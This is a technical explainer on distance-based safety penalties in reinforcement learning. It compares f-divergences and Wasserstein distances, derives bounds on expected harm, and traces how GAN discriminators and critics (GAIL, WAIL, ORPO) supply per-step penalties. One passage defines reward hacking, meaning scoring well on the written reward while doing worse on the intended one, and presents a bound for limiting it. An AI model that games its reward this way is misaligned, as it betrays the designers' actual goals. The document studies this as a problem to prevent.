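# Distances between state and trajectory distributions as safety penalties in reinforcement learning

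## Policies as distributions, and how to measure the distance between them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. A designer specifies what earns reward, and a training algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever scored well. But written rewards leave out things that matter. If a warehouse robot is rewarded only for speed, nothing in its reward encourages it to slow down near people, and more training only makes it faster.

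One family of remedies keeps the reward but penalises the agent for departing from behaviour that people already trust, or for coming close to behaviour they know to be harmful. To set such a penalty, the designer needs to measure how different two behaviours are, and mathematics offers several ways to do so. One comes from optimal transport, a problem Gaspard Monge posed in 1781 as a question about moving earth at the least cost. The others are f-divergences, whose general form Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. These measures often differ on which of two behaviours is closer to a third, so the choice of measure can determine whether the penalty prevents harm.

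### From a policy to a distribution

At every time step the agent is in some state s, such as a robot's position or a patient's blood sugar. It picks an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy, π, is a rule that gives every action a probability in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Chance affects both the actions and the new states, so one policy can produce many different trajectories, some more often than others. A policy therefore defines a probability distribution over trajectories. Most work also uses a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ.

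The occupancy measure μ boils all this down to shares of time:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. If γ = 0.9 and an agent starts in a doorway, steps into a room and stays there, the doorway gets a share of 0.1 and the room gets 0.9. Summing the shares over actions gives the state occupancy μ(s), and many safety penalties use only that. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the occupancy measure as a policy's statistical "footprint".

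Its usefulness comes from one identity. Write J(π) for the expected discounted reward, again with the factor 1 − γ in front. Every visit to the pair (s, a) at time t adds γᵗ R(s, a) to the total, so one can collect all the terms that belong to the same pair, and what remains is a plain average:

J(π) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

*Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (Nachum and Dai, 2020) and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) both start from this form. The policy affects the expected reward only through μ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected reward under every reward function, including the one the designer meant but failed to write down. The same holds for any safety cost that depends on states and actions, so an agent whose occupancy measure exactly matches that of a trusted policy has the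 same expected cost as that policy. The rest of the theory deals with approximate matches.

The agent cannot simply choose its footprint, though. The time it spends in a state has to come from somewhere: either the agent started there or it arrived from another state. In symbols,

μ(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states, P gives the chance of each move, and the sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). A distribution that breaks this balance belongs to no policy at all. An expert's map of safe cells will usually break it, since the agent has to cross corridors to get anywhere, and then the distance to the map can never reach zero however well the agent behaves.

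### The penalty

Nearly everything that follows is a variation on one objective:

maximise J(π) − λ · D(μ, ν)

Here ν is the reference distribution, D is a measure of distance, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay close to the reference. With λ = 2, a change of behaviour that adds one unit of distance increases the agent's objective only if it also adds more than two units of average reward. The reference may come from a base policy (a trusted policy that someone has already run), recordings of safe behaviour or an expert's map. If the designer has examples of bad behaviour instead, with distribution υ, the sign flips and the agent maximises J(π) + λ · D(μ, υ). Zhu and colleagues combine both cases in one formula, in which the sign of the weight determines whether the term attracts or repels. They class imitation and safety as uses of attraction, and exploration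 and diversity as uses of repulsion. Repulsion from known hazards is also a safety use, but it can fail in different ways, as the corridor example below will show.

The formula does not specify what D should compare. Perhaps the most obvious choice is to compare the agent's action probabilities with those of the base policy in each state, and average the difference over the states the agent visits. This action penalty is easy to compute because both sets of probabilities are available, but it can be small even when the two policies lead to very different states. Suppose a robot is in a room with an open door onto a stairwell from which it cannot return. At each step the base policy goes through the door with probability 1%, and a new policy does so with probability 2%. The policies differ by one percentage point, and only in the room. Yet with γ = 0.99, the base policy spends just under 50%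 of its discounted time in the stairwell, and the new policy spends 66% there, because the small difference in action probabilities compounds over many steps. An occupancy penalty measures this larger difference directly, since it compares how much time the two policies spend in each state.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem using a construction of this kind. They assume that the written reward correlates with the intended one in the situations the base policy meets, which seems a fair description of a reward written in good faith. For any f-divergence between action distributions, and any increasing function used to scale it, there is an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalised objective but does worse on what the designer intended. No choice of f-divergence or scaling therefore makes action penalties safe in every environment, though the theorem does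 not show that they usually fail. If each episode consists of one state and one action, as when a chatbot's whole reply counts as a single action, the two kinds of f-divergence penalty are the same. With the KL divergence, they are also the same, up to a constant factor, when each word counts as a separate action, because adding a given word to a text has only one possible result and only one sequence of words leads to any given text.

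Whole trajectories carry more information than state occupancies. Suppose one robot enters a hot zone on every run and leaves after a single step, while another enters on one run in ten and stays for ten steps. Ignoring discounting, both spend the same average time in the heat, so comparing state occupancies cannot separate them. The difference matters if ten steps in the heat would destroy a robot. The usual remedy is to compute a summary of each trajectory, such as its longest stay in the heat, and compare the distributions of the summaries. The penalty then covers only differences that the summary captures.

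### Distances from ratios

Suppose the designer has settled on comparing visits. The f-divergences start from the density ratio w(s) = μ(s)/ν(s), which is how many times more often the agent visits a state than the reference does. One chooses a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the reference:

D_f(μ‖ν) = Σ ν(s) f(w(s))

When the two distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. The choice of f determines how steeply the penalty grows as ratios move away from 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is Σ μ log(μ/ν). Total variation (TV) is half the sum of |μ − ν|, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of states. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) is the average of the KL divergences from μ and from ν to their equal mixture. Chi-squared (χ²) is Σ (μ − ν)²/ν, which equals the density ratio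 averaged over the agent's distribution, minus one.

Suppose the reference spends 1% of its time in a hazardous state and 99% elsewhere. The table shows the four divergences for an agent that spends 10% of its time in the hazardous state and for one that spends 50% there, using natural logarithms.

| Divergence | f(t) | Agent at 10% | Agent at 50% | No overlap at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |
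| Jensen-Shannon | ½[t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | 0.022 | 0.19 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| KL | t log t | 0.14 | 1.6 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.82 | 24 | infinite |

Between the two agents, total variation grows about fivefold, KL elevenfold and chi-squared thirtyfold. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the KL and chi-squared increases by writing both divergences in terms of the logarithm of the density ratio. As that logarithm rises, the KL penalty grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. Chi-squared therefore seems to suit a designer who worries that the agent will suddenly frequent places that were rarely visited before.

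In the last column, the ratio has a zero denominator. By convention, agent mass in a state that the reference never visits contributes that mass times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. For t log t and (t − 1)² the limit is infinite, so any such mass makes the whole divergence infinite. The limit is ½ for total variation and ½ log 2 for Jensen-Shannon, which is why both are bounded above.

Of these measures, only total variation is a distance in the everyday sense. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) points out that f-divergences in general are not symmetric and do not satisfy the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). For KL, the direction matters in practice. KL(μ‖ν) becomes large when the agent goes where the reference hardly ever does, while KL(ν‖μ) becomes large when the agent neglects places that the reference visits. The first direction is usually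 the sensible one for a safety penalty, because a robot that skips half of its trusted route rarely endangers anyone.

### Distances from moving mass

The Wasserstein distance starts from somewhere else entirely. Picture the agent's occupancy as a pile of sand over the states, and the reference as another pile of the same total weight. The distance is the least total cost of reshaping one pile into the other. To make that exact, one first fixes a ground cost c(x, y), the price of moving one unit of mass from x to y. A transport plan Γ is a table whose entry Γ(x, y) is the amount that moves from x to y. Its rows have to add up to μ and its columns to ν, so that all the agent's mass leaves and the reference pile is complete at the end. Then

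W₁(μ, ν) = min over plans Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) c(x, y)

The subscript 1 means that the ground cost is an ordinary distance rather than, say, its square. A plan may split mass. If the agent is entirely at x and the reference is half at y and half at z, half of the agent's mass goes to each. On a line with the usual distance, the best plan can be found without a search by matching the mass of the two distributions in order from left to right. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) gives this rule as an integral over quantiles. In more dimensions, finding the best plan takes more computation.

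Every Wasserstein distance depends on a ground cost, which someone has to choose. Zhu and colleagues regard this choice as the main modelling freedom in the approach. Changing the ground cost can change the best plan for moving one distribution onto the other, and can change which policy is nearer. Units matter too. If a state lists position in metres and temperature in kelvin, the temperature may dominate the distance unless someone rescales it.

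### A corridor with a cliff

Suppose a corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The reference distribution puts all its probability on cell 0. Policy A spends all its time in cell 1, and policy B in cell 10.

The f-divergences are the same for A and B. Neither shares any cell with the reference, so for both of them KL and chi-squared are infinite, Jensen-Shannon is log 2 and total variation is 1. The Wasserstein distance, with the number of cells as ground cost, is 1 for A and 10 for B. This simplifies an example that *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses to explain why image generators were hard to train. In that example, mass is spread evenly along each of two parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart. KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation have the values above for every nonzero θ, and the Wasserstein distance is |θ|. (The paper's formula for Jensen-Shannon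 omits the factor ½ needed to get log 2.) The difference matters considerably for an agent that learns in small steps, because moving B back from cell 10 to cell 9 lowers the Wasserstein penalty by one but does not change the f-divergences.

Smoothing the reference makes KL finite but still does not distinguish A from B. Suppose the reference keeps 99% of its mass in cell 0 and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all eleven cells. Cells 1 and 10 then hold 1/1100 each. KL is log 1100, about 7.0, for both A and B, because the formula does not use the cell numbers.

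A Wasserstein penalty can lead training to select an unsafe policy, even though the Wasserstein distance has looked like the better tool so far. Suppose cell 1 is a cliff, so that policy A, one step from the reference, ends up at the bottom of a ravine, while policy B is ten steps away on solid ground. The penalty for A is a tenth of the penalty for B, so with equal rewards and any positive λ, training selects A.

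The error comes from the ground cost, which measured distance along the floor when the designer cared about falling, rather than from optimal transport itself. The f-divergences don't reveal the danger either, since they put A and B equally far from the reference. Zhu and colleagues recommend ground costs that reflect the physics or the goal of the task, including safety margins, wherever such measures exist. In the corridor, one could add 100 to the ground cost of every move into or out of the cliff cell. A then lies 101 from the reference, while B still lies 10 from it because its mass can move straight to cell 0 without stopping at cell 1. This gives the right order, but it requires knowing where the cliff is, and a penalty of this kind is most attractive when nobody has a full list of the hazards.

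The template's other sign gives a second way to use the same knowledge, by rewarding distance from an unsafe distribution υ. If we put υ in cell 1 and return to the plain ground cost, the agent maximises −λ W₁(μ, ν) + λ W₁(μ, υ). Policy A scores −λ + 0 = −λ, and policy B scores −10λ + 9λ = −λ. They tie because each step beyond cell 1 adds λ to both the penalty and the reward. Doubling the weight on the unsafe term breaks the tie, giving B 8λ and A −λ. But an agent that stays in cell 0 gets only 2λ, so the best policy is now to go to the far end of the corridor, however long it is. A reward for distance therefore needs an upper limit, which Jensen-Shannon and total variation have. Their flatness is useful here because an agent that shares no states with υ gains nothing by moving further away.

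### What a small distance guarantees

A distance penalty is only a proxy for safety. Let g(s) be the harm per step in state s, and let C(μ) = Σ μ(s) g(s) be its expected value. A designer who knew g could put it directly in the reward. A distance penalty can help when she doesn't know g, because a small distance limits the change C(μ) − C(ν) for a whole class of functions g at once, and that class depends on which distance she uses.

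For the Wasserstein distance the class is costs of limited slope: moving from x to y changes the cost by at most L · c(x, y). The proof takes one line. Since the best plan Γ has rows that add up to μ and columns that add up to ν,

C(μ) − C(ν) = Σ Γ(x, y) (g(x) − g(y)) ≤ L Σ Γ(x, y) c(x, y) = L · W₁(μ, ν)

No tighter bound of this form is possible, because W₁ equals the largest difference in averages between the two distributions over all functions with slope at most 1 (Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality). In the corridor, suppose the cliff has a cost of 100 and every other cell has a cost of 0. The cost jumps by 100 in one step, so L = 100, and the bound for policy A is 100 × 1 = 100, which is exactly the cost A incurs. Treating W₁ = 1 as safe assumes that harm changes gradually from one cell to the next. The revised ground cost brings L just below 1, and the bound for B falls from a useless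 1,000 to about 10.

Total variation needs no geometry. If g lies between 0 and some maximum G, then

C(μ) − C(ν) ≤ G · TV(μ, ν),

because the worst the agent can do is take all the mass that it moves from harmless states to the most harmful one. *Tracking Drift* (2026) uses a looser version for quantities of either sign, with the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, in place of TV. The bound survives any cliff, however steep. The price is that total variation has no notion of nearly right: *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) objects that it treats all non-identical observations as equally distant. An agent that always stands one millimetre from where the reference stands gets the maximum value of 1.

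The two guarantees coincide when the ground cost is 1 between any two different states, because the Wasserstein distance then equals total variation and the slope L equals the range of the cost. For other ground costs, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that W₁ is at most TV times the largest ground cost. The proof leaves the mass shared by the two distributions in place and bounds the ground cost of moving the rest by its maximum. On a bounded space, a small total variation therefore implies a small Wasserstein distance, but the converse fails, as policy A shows.

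A bound on KL also limits the rise in expected cost, because Pinsker's inequality, which *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) states as TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds total variation in terms of KL. The expected cost can then rise by at most G√(KL/2). A KL of 0.02 limits the rise to a tenth of the maximum cost. Once KL reaches 2, the bound gives no information, since total variation never exceeds 1. The bound is also rather loose at smaller values of KL. For the agent that spends 10% of its time in the hazard, with a cost of 100 there, the expected cost rises from 1 to 10. The total variation bound gives the exact rise of 9, while the KL bound gives 27.

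Chi-squared has a bound of a different kind, in which the maximum of the cost does not appear. Let ḡ be the average of g under the reference and σ its standard deviation there. Subtracting the constant ḡ changes nothing, because μ − ν sums to zero, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality does the rest:

C(μ) − C(ν) = Σ (μ − ν)(g − ḡ) = Σ [(μ − ν)/√ν] · [√ν (g − ḡ)]

≤ √(Σ (μ − ν)²/ν) · √(Σ ν (g − ḡ)²) = √χ²(μ‖ν) · σ

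Laidlaw and colleagues apply this step to the gap between a written reward and the intended one, and they base their method for limiting reward hacking on it. Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward while doing worse on the intended one. Statisticians have long called the inequality the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound, as do the MIT lecture notes *Classical asymptotics in statistics*.

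Chi-squared can give a much tighter bound than total variation when disasters are rare. Suppose the reference meets a cost of 100 once in 10,000 steps and no cost otherwise, so σ is about 1. An agent shifts its time among the harmless states, spending 50% more in one half of them and 50% less in the other. Total variation is 0.25, and its bound allows the expected cost to rise by 25. Chi-squared is also 0.25, but its bound allows a rise of only √0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The chi-squared bound is tighter because visiting the disaster even fifty times as often as the reference does would use up almost all of the 0.25.

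This bound is useful only for disasters that the reference policy has encountered. If the reference never went over the cliff, σ doesn't reflect the cost of falling, and an agent that steps off makes chi-squared infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. A finite chi-squared does rule out any visit to a state the reference never entered. All of these bounds limit only the change from the reference, so an agent that stays close to a reckless base policy is guaranteed only to be about as reckless. They also apply to the average cost per step. Bounding the total discounted cost requires dividing by 1 − γ, which multiplies every figure by 100 at γ = 0.99.

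An action penalty yields a guarantee of the same sort, with the horizon in it. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) takes the balance equation for the new policy and for the old one and subtracts them. Part of the difference in occupancy is last step's difference, which the dynamics carry forward without enlarging it, times γ. The rest comes from the new choice of actions, and in each state it is no larger than the gap between the two action distributions. Solving for the total gives

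TV(μ, ν) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × (average TV between the action distributions, over the states the old policy visits)

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 99. For the robot beside the stairwell, the bound is about 50 percentage points, while the true shift is 17. To guarantee with this bound that visits shift by no more than one percentage point, a designer has to keep the average difference in actions to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

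## How a distance becomes a training signal: GAN discriminators and Wasserstein critics

A small distance from the reference limits how far expected harm can rise, but the agent still has to learn to keep the distance small. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, whereas D(μ, ν) is a single number for the whole occupancy measure. An individual step has no distance of its own, because whether one more visit to the stairwell makes the agent more or less like the reference depends on how much time it already spends there.

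### One penalty per step

The way around this is to ask how fast the distance would grow if the agent spent slightly more time in state s. That rate is the partial derivative of D with respect to μ(s); call it d(s). If the policy has adjustable parameters θ, the chain rule gives

∇θ D(μ, ν) = Σ d(s) ∇θ μ(s)

The right-hand side is also the gradient of Σ μ(s) d(s) with the numbers d(s) frozen, and that sum has the same form as the expected reward, Σ μ R. An ordinary algorithm can therefore follow the gradient of J(π) − λD if each step pays

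r(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ d(s)

and the designer recomputes d as the policy changes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rely on this step for distances defined as a maximum over cost functions: freeze the cost function that attains the maximum, and the gradient of the distance is the usual policy gradient for that cost.

For an f-divergence, only one term of Σ ν f(μ/ν) contains μ(s), and differentiating it gives d(s) = f′(w(s)), where w = μ/ν is the density ratio. This is log w(s) + 1 for KL and 2(w(s) − 1) for chi-squared. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the largest value of Σ μh − Σ νh over all functions h with slope at most 1, and h* is a function that attains it. A small change in μ can also change which h is best, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum, so d(s) = h*(s).

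For the earlier example of a reference that spends 1% of its time in a hazard, the table shows how much larger the penalty is for a step in the hazard than for a step elsewhere, with λ = 1.

| Distance | d(s) | Agent at 10% | Agent at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log(2w/(w + 1)) | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| KL | log w + 1 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Chi-squared | 2(w − 1) | 18 | 99 |
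| Wasserstein, ground cost 1 | h*(s) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each step in the hazard earns 3 more in task reward than a step elsewhere, and the agent can divide its time as it likes. Training settles where the extra penalty for a step in the hazard also equals 3. At that point the agent spends 17% of its time in the hazard under KL, 2.5% under chi-squared, and more than 99% under Jensen-Shannon. Under total variation or Wasserstein, the extra penalty stays at 1 however often the agent enters the hazard, so the agent ends up spending all its time there. Raising λ above 3 would bring it back to the reference's 1%. With these two distances, at least in a world with two states, raising the penalty weight λ changes the agent's behavior abruptly instead of gradually reducing its time in the hazard.

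Recomputing d matters as much as computing it correctly. If the KL penalty is frozen at 2.4, the hazard still yields a net 0.6 more reward per step than anywhere else, and an agent trained to convergence would spend all its time there. The next update to d would then make the penalty very large and drive the agent out. In practice, designers change the policy in small steps and update d between them.

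### Density ratios from a classifier

The recipe requires w(s) or h*(s), but in a large environment the designer knows neither. Counting visits doesn't work because a robot with continuous joint angles never reaches exactly the same state twice. The designer does have two batches of sampled states, one from the agent's visits and one from the reference.

Researchers in image generation had already faced this problem. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs y, the estimated probability that the image comes from a collection of real ones. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell real images from generated ones and changing the generator so that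 its images score higher.

Write p for the distribution of real images and q for that of generated ones. The discriminator maximises

E_p[log y(x)] + E_q[log(1 − y(x))]

If the discriminator outputs y for an image x, that image contributes p(x) log y + q(x) log(1 − y) to the objective, where p is the data density and q is the generator's. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives the maximum, y = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Substituting this into the objective gives 2·JS(p, q) − log 4. A generator trained against an optimal discriminator therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, although neither network computes it.

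For a safety penalty, the optimal discriminator is more useful than the adversarial game. Its output y satisfies y/(1 − y) = p/q, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of samples from each distribution gives the density ratio directly. If the classifier separates agent states from reference states, and the hazard accounts for 10% of the agent's states and 1% of the reference states, its optimal output there is 10/11, or odds of ten to one. Training it requires only samples, not a formula for either distribution. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) stresses this advantage for what it calls implicit distributions, which can be sampled from but not written down. An occupancy measure is one example.

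The ratio estimate is unreliable when the discriminator's output is close to 0 or 1. An output of 0.999 means a ratio of about 1,000 and an output of 0.9999 means about 10,000, though the outputs differ by less than a thousandth. The logarithm in the KL penalty reduces this tenfold error to a difference of 2.3, while the chi-squared penalty keeps the full error. So chi-squared, which reacts most strongly to rare states, also depends most on classifying them accurately.

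The link to Jensen-Shannon divergence holds only if the class of discriminators is rich enough, a condition that *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025) restates. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that training the discriminator to completion would take too much computation and would overfit on finite data, so they made one discriminator update for each generator update. The discriminator used in practice therefore only approximates the perfect one that the theory assumes.

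### A bound for every f-divergence

A classifier gives Jensen-Shannon, and one can convert its ratio into other divergences afterwards. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to train for any f-divergence directly, building on earlier work on estimating divergences from samples. Their argument uses the fact that a convex curve lies above all its tangent lines. If f*(t) is the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u, then for every t

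f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t),

with equality when t is the slope of f at u. Choose a separate t for each state, call it T(s), set u = w(s), and average over the reference. Because ν(s)w(s) = μ(s), the result is

D_f(μ‖ν) ≥ E_μ[T(s)] − E_ν[f*(T(s))]

Both terms on the right are averages that can be estimated from samples, so a network T can be trained to maximize the right-hand side. The bound is exact when T(s) = f′(w(s)), which is the step penalty d(s) from the recipe, so one network provides both an estimate of the distance and the training signal. For KL, f*(t) is exp(t − 1). Nachum and Dai give a version for distributions that sum to one, which replaces the second average with log E_ν[exp T] and is always at least as tight.

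With the chi-squared divergence, f*(t) = t²/4 + t. For the agent that spends 10% of its time in the hazard, the ideal T is 18 there and −0.18 elsewhere, and the bound equals the true divergence of 0.82. If training stops when T is only halfway to these values, at 9 and −0.09, the bound gives 0.61 and the agent receives half the proper penalty. Apart from sampling error, a weak network always understates the distance. This is dangerous when the agent should stay close to a reference, because drift looks smaller than it is. When the agent should stay away from an unsafe distribution, the same error is cautious, because the true separation is at least as large as the estimate. Training is also no longer adversarial in that case, since the agent and the network are both trained to increase the same quantity.

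Nowozin and colleagues tested their method on a problem with known exact answers, fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. For all five divergences they tried, the learned objective was slightly below the best achievable divergence, for instance 0.2801 against 0.2831 for KL and 0.6379 against 0.6457 for Pearson's chi-squared. No single Gaussian could match the mixture, so the best fit depended on the divergence. The fitted mean was about 1.0 under KL, 1.6 under reverse KL and 0.6 under chi-squared. Similarly, when no policy can reproduce an expert's state distribution, the choice of divergence affects which policy the agent learns.

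### Critics with limited slope

For the Wasserstein distance, the designer needs h*, the function of limited slope that best separates the two distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network to approximate it by maximising the difference between the network's average output on real images and its average on generated ones. They called the network a critic because it scores samples rather than classifying them, and its output can exceed 1. With the reference in cell 0 of the corridor and the agent in cell 10, the optimal critic is h*(x) = x for every cell in between, so it slopes steadily down to the reference.

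The second network should therefore be trained longer when it is a Wasserstein critic than when it is a GAN discriminator. When a discriminator is nearly perfect, its output becomes flat around the generated images, and the generator gets almost no gradient. A critic's gradient becomes more reliable with more training, so Arjovsky and colleagues ran five critic updates for every generator update.

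The slope limit is hard to enforce. Without it, multiplying the critic's output by a thousand would also multiply the estimated distance by a thousand. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which bounds the slope by some constant K that depends on the network's structure. The critic then estimates K times the Wasserstein distance at best. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the limit because a wide range makes training slow and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks.

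*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed et al., 2017) found that weight clipping pushed weights to the two ends of the permitted range and left critics that captured only crude features of the data. In a 12-layer network, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping thresholds tested. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that very few of the functions a clipped network can represent reach the maximum slope that clipping allows, so the optimal critic is almost never among them.

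Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. The critic still maximises the difference in averages, but it now pays

κ · E[(‖∇h(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

where x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one, and κ is 10 in all their experiments. They chose these lines because the optimal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join matched samples, and because checking the slope everywhere is impossible. To test the method they drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on small photographs. With a score of 5 on an automatic measure of image quality as the bar, 147 designs passed only with the gradient penalty, 42 passed both with it and as ordinary GANs, and none passed only as an ordinary GAN. They had picked the range of designs to show where their method does well, as they say openly. The penalty has lasted all the same.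 *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) uses it in place of clipping, with the same squared form and the same straight lines.

### From image generator to agent

Almost every part of a GAN has a counterpart in reinforcement learning.

| Image generation | Safety penalty or imitation |
|---|---|
| Real images | States from the reference |
| Generated images | States the agent visits |
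| Random input numbers | Chance in the agent's actions and in the environment |
| Generator | Policy and environment together |
| Discriminator or critic | The same kind of network, applied to states |
| Gradient passed back through the image | Reward at each step |

GANs and reinforcement learning differ in the last row. In a GAN, the algorithm can calculate how each pixel should change to improve the score, and then how each of the generator's weights should change to alter that pixel. An agent's states come from an environment whose workings are unknown, so the algorithm cannot trace the score back from a robot's position to the policy's weights. It can only try actions, observe which states follow, and favour the actions that led to better scores. The discriminator or critic therefore serves as a reward function, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase that reward.

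Ho and Ermon built the first well-known method of this kind, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The agent gets recordings of an expert but no task reward, so the earlier objective reduces to the distance to the reference. Previous approaches, known as inverse reinforcement learning, first inferred a cost function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trained an agent on it, often solving a complete reinforcement learning problem at every round of inference. Ho and Ermon proved that this two-step procedure amounts to choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and that the restriction on the cost function determines how closeness is measured. One such restriction gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence. GAIL minimises this divergence minus an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the objective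 in the same form.

In each round of GAIL, the agent first runs its current policy and records states and actions. The discriminator then takes one step towards distinguishing them from the expert's. Finally, the policy takes one step to lower the average of log y, where y is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the agent. At the discriminator's optimum, log y equals log(w/(w + 1)), which is the Jensen-Shannon entry in the table of derivatives, doubled and shifted by a constant. Because the gradient estimates are noisy, GAIL uses trust region policy optimisation for the policy step, which limits how far each update can move the action probabilities.

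"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. On the simulated robots other than Reacher, a jointed arm, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of expert recordings. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each recorded state, never got above 60%. On Reacher, cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL. Although GAIL often needed less expert data than cloning, it needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

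Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but it can if a fall ends the episode. GAIL's reward, −log y, is positive at every step, so it favours staying upright regardless of what the expert did. A penalty that is positive at every step has the opposite effect, and can make crashing early the best way to keep the total penalty low. The "+1" in the KL derivative is also a constant added at every step, so it can't always be ignored.

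*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) replaces the discriminator with a critic. It considers the worst-case gap between the expert's and the agent's performance when the true reward could be any function in some class. Minimizing this gap is the same as minimizing a distance between their distributions, and the class determines which distance. Rewards between −1 and 1 give total variation, up to a factor of two. Rewards of limited slope give W₁, and the critic is the reward with the largest gap. A designer who believes that nearby states should have similar rewards therefore has a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

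On the same kinds of task, their agent came close to expert performance in all nine environments with a single expert trajectory of about 50 steps. Their version of GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations on Reacher. However, performance on the humanoid fell as the number of demonstrations grew, which they attributed to variation in the expert.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that their critic remains a proper reward function after training, whereas GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere. They are right about the discriminator, and this is desirable in a penalty because an agent that matches the reference should receive no extra penalty. Their claim about the critic is doubtful in theory. Once the two distributions are equal, every function of limited slope has the same mean under both, so all of them are optimal and the one that remains depends on the course of training. Neither network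 is safe to save and reuse on a new agent without updating it.

Adding the task reward back to an imitation objective turns the imitation term into a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues do this in ORPO, an algorithm that uses a discriminator to estimate a chi-squared occupancy penalty. They cite GAIL as the precedent.

### Whether f-divergences need overlap

The standard argument for Wasserstein critics is that f-divergences give no gradient when the two distributions do not overlap. Zhu and colleagues apply this argument to imitation, where early in training the learner mostly visits states that the expert never did, so a Jensen-Shannon discriminator may saturate and a KL term may be undefined. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also motivate their method by saying that f-divergences require overlap.

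The argument is correct in theory, both for whole policies, as the corridor example showed, and for single steps. If the agent divides its time among cells 5 to 10 and the reference stays in cell 0, the exact Jensen-Shannon penalty is ½ log 2 in every cell the agent visits, while the Wasserstein critic's penalty is 5 in cell 5 and 10 in cell 10.

But this argument comes from image generation, and it is somewhat weaker in reinforcement learning. A generator improves only through small changes to the images it already makes, whereas an agent explores. If its policy gives every action some probability, the agent will occasionally visit any state it can reach, including cell 0, where the density ratio is tiny and the Jensen-Shannon reward is very large. Reinforcement learning can then pass the value of that state back to the cells that lead to it. For an agent, a lack of overlap therefore looks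 more like a rare reward than no reward. This hardly matters in a short corridor, but in a large environment the agent may never reach the reference by chance, and the practical result is then as bad as the theory suggests.

Without overlap, KL is finite only if the designer smooths the reference, and the effect depends on the shape of the smoothing. Spreading a little of the reference evenly over the corridor, as before, encourages the agent to explore by dividing its time among many cells, but does not direct it towards cell 0. Blurring the reference with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of two cells does direct it there, because −log ν then rises with the square of the distance from cell 0. Apart from a constant, it is 10.1 in cell 9 and 12.5 in cell 10. However, the blur also introduces a geometry with the same weakness as before. The cliff in cell 1 now has 88% of the density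 of cell 0, so falling off it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues describe added noise as the traditional remedy in image models too, where it makes the pictures blurry.

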